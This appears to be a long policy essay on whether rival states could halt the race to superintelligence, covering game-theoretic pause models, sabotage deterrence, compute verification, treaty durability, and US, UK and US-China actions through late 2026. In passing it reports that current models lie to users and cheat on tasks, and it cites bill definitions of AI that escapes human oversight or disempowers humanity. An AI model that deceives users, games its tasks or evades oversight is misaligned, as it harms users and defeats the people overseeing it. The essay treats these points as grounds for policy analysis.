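When C is 1, a state does better to race whatever its rival does, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 5, the payoff against a rival that pauses is 0.08 for racing and 0.50 for pausing, so the best reply to a pause is to pause. This is true once C exceeds about 1.6. Racing remains the best reply to a racing rival until C reaches about 8.9. Above that, a state does better to pause even if its rival races, because pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%.

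Roussel and colleagues find four regions in all. The table below applies their formulas to a pair of equal states and to a pair with a clear leader. The leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice (a Δ of 0.2).

| Region | Stable outcome | Equal states | Clear leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
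| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

A clear leader gains little by cutting corners, but a laggard that races while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, a lead makes a pause easier, because the leader will pause anyway and the laggard does best to pause too. If they fear a catastrophe only moderately, the laggard races while the leader pauses.

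How bad it is to lose also matters. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, equal states should respond to a rival's pause by pausing too once C is above about 0.8. This gives some support to *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which recommends making the United States better able to withstand a rival's AI. The paper doesn't propose slowing AI down, but a country that could live with coming second would also find it safer to stop. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines such resilience with mutual restraint.

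Two of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. That is a reason to look closely at the assumptions, but researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reached a similar result without recommending a ban. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If one country speeds up alone, the slower one still wins with probability x. Speeding up imposes a cost c on both. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

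(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and in a trust dilemma if c is larger. If winning is worth 80 more than losing and x is 20%, the dividing line is a cost of 24.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one develops AGI, and collect returns on their investment in the meantime. Restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and if careful development earns more in the meantime. As of late 2026, neither condition looks likely to be met. Some people think AGI has already arrived, and AI companies earn money from each new model.

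### What the models take for granted

Roussel and colleagues justify using only two players on the grounds that few countries have the chips and the talent. They expect more players would leave less room for a pause, as in the older model. Two seems a fair simplification as long as so few countries are at the frontier.

The assumption that both governments see the same danger is more doubtful. Suppose two equal states disagree, and America puts C at 5 while China puts it at 1. China will race whatever America does, and America's best reply to a racing rival is to race. Both race, even though America would gladly have stopped. For a pause to hold, each government must be afraid and believe that the other is too. But either might exaggerate its fear to get its rival to slow down.

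Their values may also differ. When W is 1, zero on the model's scale means living under a victorious rival. A government that thinks this is as bad as extinction sets C to zero and races. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. Most people would probably agree with him that extinction is worse, but heads of government don't often say so when they talk about their rivals. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium at present, though they expect there to be more as experts, voters and governments take the danger more seriously.

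Changing the estimate of the danger matters less than one might expect. The 15% comes from surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If racing carried only a 5% risk, equal states would need a C of about 2.9, instead of 1.6, before a pause became the best reply to a pause. A pause also carries no risk in the model, which is surely too generous. If careful development carried a 5% risk and racing 15%, the threshold for C would be about 2. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good can accept any of these changes and still want a mutual pause.

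However, the people who run a government may have different interests from the country as a whole. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president also has to win elections, which reward a focus on the short term. Leaders may also have personal reasons to hurry. A reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, suggests that leaders who come to take extinction seriously will also take seriously the chance of living far longer. Bostrom calculates that older people should generally want an earlier launch, and the leaders of both countries are over seventy.

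### Threatening sabotage

Governments that can't trust each other might still be able to deter each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a standoff they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with covert interference and go on to cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually wider hostilities. Such a standoff could arise without anyone planning it, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent.

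The threat of sabotage lowers the payoff from racing. In the example of equal states, when C was 1, racing against a pausing rival was worth 0.57 and pausing was worth 0.50. A chance of about 13% that sabotage would hand victory to the rival would be enough to make pausing the better choice. The threat could therefore deter even a government that has little fear of losing control.

But each side has to know when to carry it out. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that it is unclear which AI developments would justify an attack. Hendrycks replied that one such red line could be a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research without people, which would take months to produce a superintelligence and would be visible to rivals. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, objects that this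 red line leaves almost no time to react and that companies approach it in small steps. Events have since supported this objection. Even METR couldn't say for certain whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's threshold for automating research, and a foreign government would usually know less.

Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept making progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers manage without huge data centres, leaving attackers without an obvious target. A delay may also not deter a government that expects to dominate the world.

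Carrying out the threat would be dangerous for the attacker too. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders expect that, the threat won't deter them. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that either country would get far enough ahead to dominate, since only months separate them. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the proposal, arguing that full automation of AI research is the most plausible route to dominance. Such automation could turn a few months' lead into a very large gap, which would give the country behind a strong reason to act. That incentive makes the threat more believable, but also makes war more likely if the threat fails.

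MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could monitor either more easily, and an attack would come long before anyone had a decisive weapon. But countries would have to give up some benefits of AI. They would also have to agree on where the line was, so the threat of attack would mostly serve to enforce a treaty.

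### Fear of disaster and dislike of success

These models are less useful to a government that simply prefers the present world than to one that fears catastrophe. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states that both pause get 0.50 each because one of them will later build superintelligence safely. The "pause" is therefore a careful way of building superintelligence, and the model doesn't include the outcome a status quo advocate wants, in which nobody ever builds it.

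*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* does include that outcome and gives it a value of zero. Let V be the value of winning, D the harm of a disaster, and q the chance that a superintelligence causes one. If the rival stops, stopping is the best reply when

q > V/(V + D)

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, q must be above 50%, but if it is nine times as bad, q only needs to be above 10%.

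Dislike of a transformed world can enter this formula through V. A government that didn't want such a world, even as the winner, would put V at zero or below and would stop whenever its rival did, even if q were zero. But if its rival wanted the prize and raced, the government would have to choose between a transformed world it controlled and one its rival controlled. It would probably race too, and build something it wished nobody had, much like the parents who paid for AI subscriptions they would have preferred to see banned for all students.

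Fear of disaster is a better basis for an agreement than a preference for the world as it is, because a disaster would strike both countries and the same evidence of danger can persuade both. No experiment could show a government that it ought to prefer the present world. But a halt that rests on fear weakens as the danger falls. If both governments think a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and safety research lowers the chance of disaster, q, from 20% to 5%, each has a reason to race again. If they also think winning would do them more good than losing would do them harm, and q is close enough to zero, both would rather race than have nobody build superintelligence.

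The threat of sabotage would not weaken in the same way, because it depends partly on each country's fear of being dominated, and a perfectly obedient superintelligence in a rival's hands would be at least as frightening as an unreliable one. It is therefore the only arrangement here that could still restrain two governments after researchers had made AI safe. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and a status quo advocate would need it to last much longer than that.

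## How long a halt could be made to last

An agreement to halt AI development would have to outlast the governments that signed it. Most people who want one need it to hold only until researchers have made AI safe, which might take ten years or forty. A status quo advocate needs it to hold for as long as anyone wants to keep the present world. During that time, chips may get cheaper and researchers may find better methods.

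### What inspectors can count

Frontier AI takes many thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia and Huawei are among the few that design them, and the factories are in the United States, China and places that depend on one or the other, such as Taiwan. Compute can also be measured, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, so an agreement can set a numerical limit that inspectors can check.

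Large data centres are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, with the companies' announcements and found inconsistencies. A government with satellites can therefore check a rival's claims about what it is building. But developers are learning to train one model across many sites, so inspectors may do better to track each chip from the factory than to search for secret buildings.

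Even when inspectors know where a chip is, they still need a way to check what it is being used for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten ways to check. A country can use some of them alone, but others require access for inspectors or special hardware, and the paper warns that states may find inspections intrusive. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, rough totals, such as the compute that went into a model, would reveal too little to catch a determined cheat. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a more demanding design, which would tap the network cables in a data centre and have the operator commit to a record of what its chips did before any of it is checked. Inspectors would then check a random sample of that record on machines with no outside connection.

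Nobody has yet built a system for verifying compliance with AI rules at scale. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

### What they can't count

Counting chips works only while a forbidden system needs many of them. The research group Epoch AI found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Chips also improve, so the same money buys more computing power each year.

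The largest training runs of 2025 used about 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how long it would be before a much smaller run could produce an equally good model, first if methods kept improving at the eight-month pace and then if a halt slowed improvement to a tenth of that pace.

| Size of the smaller run | At the past pace | At a tenth of the past pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | 4.4 years | 44 years |
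| 10^22 FLOP | 8.9 years | 89 years |
| 3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly what one good gaming card can do in a year | 10 years | 100 years |

These figures are rough. Researchers found many past improvements by running larger and larger experiments. A halt would end those experiments, so methods would probably improve more slowly even if nobody restricted research. Superintelligence may also need far more compute than any 2025 model, which would push the dangerous dates back. Still, an agreement that limits only compute would become less effective each year as methods improve.

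### A treaty meant to last decades

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is meant to deal with both problems. It would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is about a hundredth of the size of the largest runs and somewhat less than it took to train the well-known 2025 models DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using the AI they already had.

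Under the halt, nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so breaking the rules with one permitted cluster would be slow. Governments would find existing chips by combining sales records with mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and spying. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the monitored chips, while engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that could later replace some inspections.

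Since better methods would gradually make these limits ineffective, the agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. The ban would start with certain kinds of machine-learning research and might expand. Inspectors would enforce it partly by interviewing researchers, which is much less reliable than counting chips. A long halt depends heavily on the draft's research ban, because the ban determines which column of the table applies.

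The United States and China would lead an executive council, and each would check compliance for itself. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, visa bans and a cut-off of chip supplies, and the coalition would disrupt a forbidden project if necessary. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to cover the whole world because they think a halt by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

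Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades". Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and companies can't yet stop their current models from lying to users or cheating on tasks, which ought to be an easier problem. Their draft therefore has no end date. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they admit that more capable AI or new ways of developing AI could weaken it.

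### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks governments can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it, Axios reported. Its proposal, *AI 2040*, is a story in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029, then let AI improve up to a limit that they raise together. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. The group calls this Plan A and offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

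Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that its pause isn't longer partly because treaties fall apart. Agreements limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons held for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The group behind the plan expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a country hiding the other 1.5% might need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. During that time, chips and methods would improve until a university's computers were enough to train a dangerous system. Alexander thinks preventing this entirely could take measures that look authoritarian, or a general slowdown of the economy. *Executive summary*, a reader's digest of the plan, gives similar reasons for rejecting a permanent pause.

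Superintelligence could also come later than 2040. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that once people have AI they can fully trust, they should wait until 2100 if they need that long to be sure of the next step. But even that delay would do little for a status quo advocate, because most of what she wanted to keep would be gone before it began. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still do paid work by the mid-2030s, and everyone lives on a dividend from the AI economy. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The reasons for keeping a pause short are also still a problem for the advocate, because they apply to any halt.

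### An agreement with a clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how quickly a pause might weaken. Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind it, both of which pause at about the point where AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers. If the follower cheats, it advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from what the leader has already done. There is less to learn as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader therefore has 12 months to notice the cheating and restart its own work.

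In the simplest version of the model, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u)/δ

where δ is the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month, and u is how much faster the follower advances by learning from the leader than by its own research when it starts to cheat. Faster research of its own makes u smaller, and so shortens the catch-up time.

Neither country trains a stronger model during the pause, so the gap between them looks the same throughout. But both keep installing chips, and in Gan's example compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after 12 months needs 8.61 months to catch up, and one that starts after 24 months needs 5.74.

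Whether cheating pays depends on the chance of detection. Gan gives each country 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A cheat gets 3.2 if nobody catches it in time, and if somebody does, the race resumes and it gets 1.0. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheat, and let w be the number of months in which exposure would still come in time. The cheat escapes with probability e^(−mw), so complying is at least as good as cheating if

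1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

which requires m × w to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from having an agreement, so m can't exceed 0.0556. Together these conditions mean that w must be at least 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost more than the agreement was worth.

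| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both do the same amount of safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They never start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
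| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | They never start |

Matching safety research makes compliance safer, so each country has less reason to cheat and is willing to pay more for monitoring. With cheaper monitoring, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 of the planned three-year pause. By then, a country that cheated wouldn't have enough time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

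The dates depend on numbers that Gan chose. No evidence supports the payoffs or the cost of monitoring, and Gan simply assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. The example also treats being overtaken, even briefly, as a decisive loss, although in the same model a leader that did nothing throughout the pause would still be first to reach AI that surpasses the best human scientists. So 18.9 months is not a forecast for any real treaty. The finding that the time to respond shrinks is more secure, because it holds in every variation Gan tries that starts with some time to respond.

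Monitoring in this model can also deter cheating without reliably stopping it. The least monitoring that makes cheating unattractive would catch only 32% of attempts in time. That may be enough for a government, but a status quo advocate loses everything if one attempt succeeds. Cutting an attempt's chance of success to 5%, even at the start of the pause, would require an m of about 0.25, more than four times what either country would pay for.

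A pause is also harder to enforce when governments greatly fear a race. Gan reruns the example with the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that caught a rival cheating would rather stay paused than race at those odds, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. Governments that think a race would probably kill everyone need another way to punish cheating, such as sanctions or the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

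### If factories stop making the chips

In Gan's model, a pause can last only so long because compute keeps growing, which shortens the time the follower would need to catch up. Scher and colleagues would track new chips as factories make them, and a longer halt might need a cap on production. Gan doesn't model a cap on both countries' chips, but the proof that the catch-up time keeps falling assumes that research capacity keeps growing. If capacity stopped growing, the follower would still need 12 months to catch up however long the pause had lasted, and cooperation could continue if the model's other assumptions held.

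Even with a cap on chips, better methods would shorten the catch-up time, because they let the same chips do more. In the simple formula, it falls from 12 months to 6.89 once the follower's own research is about 2.6 times as fast. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so this requires nearly seven times as much *effective compute*, meaning the chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that run on them. If efficiency doubled every eight months, that increase would take less than two years even with no new chips. For the agreement to last a century, effective compute would have to grow by less than about 2% a year, so a cap on chips would do little to prolong the agreement without limits on research.

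A cap would also make hidden chips more valuable. A secret stock of old chips matters less as the rest of the world's computing power grows, but it could support the most advanced project on Earth if everyone else had stopped adding chips or scrapped their own. Chips wear out, though, and a cheat would need a factory to replace them. Factories for advanced chips depend on rare machines and a few suppliers, which makes them about the hardest part of the industry to hide. A ban on making advanced chips is therefore probably the most durable part of any halt, at least while forbidden systems still need them.

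### Early or late

Bostrom would save the pause until researchers have a finished AGI to study. He also fears that people would decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse a later one that was needed.

Another of Gan's papers, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, mostly supports pausing early. In its main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start, with the compute for improving AI moved to safety research, cuts this to 15%. Starting the pause later does no better, because what researchers learn early makes every later stage safer.

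Gan then tests Bostrom's reason for waiting. Even if safety research triples in productivity as AI improves, pausing at the start is still best. If instead half of what researchers learned early stops being useful for later systems, the best time to start the pause is about two months later, but the gain is negligible. Waiting clearly helps only if both happen. The best start is then in the tenth month, and the risk falls to 27% instead of 30%. Bostrom imagines a sharper burst of progress, which would favour waiting more. The two also mean different things by "early", since Gan's scenario begins only once AI can automate software engineering.

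A status quo advocate has a simpler reason to prefer an early halt. A late one would preserve a world that AI had already transformed.

The same model applies to *overhang*, the compute and methods that build up during a halt and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Bostrom worries that the jump would be more dangerous than steady progress. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by nearly five percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety, because developers resume with more compute and spend less time with dangerous systems on the way to the finish. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after about month 13. But this result assumes that the danger of a step depends on its size and not on its speed. That seems doubtful, because people with less time to notice mistakes will presumably correct fewer of them. In a halt meant to be permanent, overhang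 does harm even if nobody uses it, because a government gains more by ending the halt when the possible jump is bigger.

### How a halt can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some concern campaigns that fail. If campaigners warn of disaster and none comes, people may not believe the next warning. Campaigners might also become violent, or frighten the AI companies into uniting against safety researchers. These are good reasons to campaign carefully, but they don't count against a halt that governments have already agreed on.

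Others concern a halt that fails to stop all development. Developers may go underground or move to less scrupulous countries. Governments may exempt national security, which would shift the work from companies to armed forces, reduce public oversight and increase the risk that somebody uses AI to seize power. Badly written rules could burden useful products without addressing the real dangers. Most of these problems come from a partial halt, and Bostrom accepts that an international prohibition with effective verification might avoid some of them, including the shift to the military. The draft treaty is intended largely to assure governments that their rivals have no secret projects.

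If countries or companies evade a halt, the remedy is tighter enforcement, which has its own dangers. Bostrom fears that a strong control apparatus would push the world towards totalitarian rule. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but judge the risk smaller than on the present course, where AI could run a police state. That is a fair answer to people who would rather race. It is less convincing as a defence of a permanent halt over a short pause, because inspections would continue indefinitely instead of for a few years, and every later government would inherit the powers that came with them.

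A halt might also cause a recession and leave people less hopeful and more willing to fight over existing resources. The recession should pass, but H.F.'s world would eventually have to give up growth permanently, so an advocate of that world can't treat the loss of hope as temporary.

The last item on Bostrom's list is that a short moratorium might become a permanent ban. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has decided to go in but finds the water cold. Each time the launch date arrives, they think "not today". They may also always be people who can wait because they have decades left to live, and by the time they are old, others have taken their place. Bostrom counts this as a failure, but for a status quo advocate it is the most hopeful item on the list. She would only need each generation to prefer leaving the decision to the next, and wouldn't have to persuade anybody that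 the present world is worth keeping for 10,000 years. Bostrom expects competition between rivals to prevent endless delay in most cases, and worries more about an international body with broad discretion over timing. The executive council in the draft treaty would be such a body.

### Whether a policed world is the one to keep

If governments adopted the draft now, most people would hardly notice the inspectors, who would work in data centres and chip factories. The world already accepts similar inspections at nuclear plants. This might be what Pugh and colleagues, following Cohen, call an organic change, like putting plumbing into an old college.

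As methods improved, the limit of 16 chips would have to come down, and once a single gaming card was enough to develop powerful AI, enforcement would mean knowing what people did on their computers at home. At the past rate of progress, that could happen within a decade or so of the start. Limits on research could postpone it for perhaps a century, but officials would have to decide which questions scientists must leave alone. Free inquiry and privacy are valuable parts of the present world, and many people would miss them more than their jobs. An advocate who wants to keep the world as it is should therefore count surveillance as a loss of something she is trying to protect. If the halt came to need inspectors in every home, she would have as much reason to oppose it as to oppose AI.

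She could ask people to give up hardware instead of privacy. In November 2010 the fastest computer in the world, China's Tianhe-1A, would have needed about 12 years to perform the 10^24 operations that the draft treaty forbids. If the world went back to the chips of 2010, inspectors could leave people's computers alone for much longer, because they would mainly have to watch the factories. This gives H.F.'s choice of year a practical advantage over keeping the world of 2026. But people would have to permanently give up a good deal of medical imaging, weather forecasting and entertainment along with the AI.

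Even that would not be enough forever. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence wouldn't need a data centre if somebody found the right method. Inspectors might delay superintelligence for several decades, or perhaps a century with strict limits on research. Over H.F.'s 10,000 years, a halt would have to depend mainly on people not wanting to build superintelligence.

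## Whether governments would choose to stop

Even if governments could enforce a halt, they might not want one enough to order it. The American and Chinese governments matter most because together they have authority over nearly every frontier developer and, directly or through allies, over the factories that make advanced chips. The companies could agree to slow down, but any one of them could break the agreement. By early December 2026, neither government had set a limit on how capable AI may become.

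The US government already limits whom chip makers may supply. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it restricts sales of advanced chips to China to protect America's lead, though it licenses some, such as Nvidia's H200 processors. These controls are one of the tools a halt would need, but the government is using them to help win the race.

### Demands for a ban

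People who agree on little else signed the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's AI, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The Statement doesn't say who would decide when there was enough scientific consensus and public support to lift the ban it calls for. This vagueness probably helped it attract such varied signers, but a law would have to be more specific.

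Sanders has tried twice to write one. In March 2026 he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the Statement in support. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Casar introduced on 23 September, is more ambitious. Besides the permanent ban and the temporary pause, it would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The largest training runs in 2025 used more than ten times as many. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalty for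 illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve them.

The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, Landes reports, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, regulation and a ban. But bills that haven't passed expire with the old Congress in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs, and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes. Not all Democrats want a ban, either. Governors Wes Moore and Gavin Newsom, both possible presidential candidates, have promoted regulation instead. A federal ban before 2029 looks unlikely,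 and a later Congress could repeal even a "permanent" one.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused but is exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one will probably make little further progress without the government's support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

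Ministers doubt that Britain can do much alone. A government spokesperson rejected a proposed "kill switch" for emergencies, saying that blocking models in Britain wouldn't prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). A commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that Britain should ban superintelligence at home first and then recruit other states, because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. A British ban would have some direct effect because Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google could move the work abroad.

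### What exactly would be illegal

Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, as far as anyone knows, so lawmakers have to describe it in advance. Sanders and Casar have published two descriptions. In their summary of 3 September, AI counts as superintelligence if it matches people, but in the announcement of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, it has to exceed them. The difference is large, although a court would go by the text of the bill.

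| Source of the definition | What would count as superintelligence | Whether systems of late 2026 would count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Act, summary of 3 September | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so | Probably |
| The Act, announcement of 23 September | AI that exceeds people across most domains | Depends on which people |
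| The Act, second test in both | AI able to disempower humanity | Apparently not |
| Sobel's bill | AI able to seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | Arguably |
| Proposed British "kill switch" amendment | AI able to compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upend international stability | Probably not |

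Current systems can do a broad range of tasks at least as well as a typical adult, including translating, summarising, writing programs and answering exam questions. The broader definition would probably cover products already on sale, unless "human" means the best human at each task. The narrower definition is ambiguous in the same way, because an AI might exceed an average adult in most kinds of intellectual work long before it exceeded a good lawyer at law and a good engineer at engineering. Writing "the best humans" into the law would remove the ambiguity, but would also let companies build AGI. The disempowerment test avoids comparisons with people, but no regulator can safely check whether a system would pass it.

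Sobel's bill tries to stop development earlier. The text that the campaign group ControlAI drafted for him, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, regulates what it calls precursors. Ministers would monitor compute and make developers take precautions against improving four AI abilities: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Deliberately working to improve one of them could count as working towards superintelligence, an offence that would carry up to life in prison, and good intentions would be no defence. The bill would also ban automated AI research, in which AI shapes the aims or methods without a person's approval at each important stage.

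These rules could stop progress well short of superintelligence. Companies already use AI to build better AI, and a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too. An advocate of a capability ceiling might therefore prefer Sobel's bill to the American one. Sobel's bill counts the four abilities only if the AI can use them with little human direction, but its definition of superintelligence, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), oddly has no such requirement. Burnham disclosed on 30 November that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which had to take some services offline. If such a tool made part of the government ineffective and seriously damaged national security, a prosecutor could argue that it was superintelligence. The kill-switch amendment, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch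 Amendment*, avoids this by applying only when the AI acts autonomously.

A limit on training compute is easier to apply, which may be why the American pause uses one. But the limit has to come down as methods improve, and a number written into law doesn't change automatically. Lawmakers may need both a number that inspectors can check now and a description of what they are trying to prevent.

### Washington and Beijing

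Trump has made the vocabulary more confusing. On 22 September he told the United Nations that American documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, Common Dreams reports. He may have meant AI in general, so the speech isn't good evidence that he has considered machines that outdo people at everything and decided he wants them. But he objects to limits on either. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", although he admitted the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)).

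Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for dealing with incidents, but they set no limits on development. It was also unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying afterwards that America "is not going to be putting on brakes". He said America led China by at least a year and that a leader doesn't open up to its rival. In some game models, a clear lead makes a country more willing to pause, but only if it fears a catastrophe enough. Trump doesn't seem to fear one that much.

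The November meeting in Shenzhen added a little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes that agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December.

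All of this mainly reduces the danger that an accident or a misunderstanding during the race will start a war, and it doesn't slow anybody down. It could make a halt easier to negotiate later, because officials would already have compared tests and reported accidents to each other. Xi's words also commit him to less than they seem to, since a government can want AI under human control and still want as much of it as possible.

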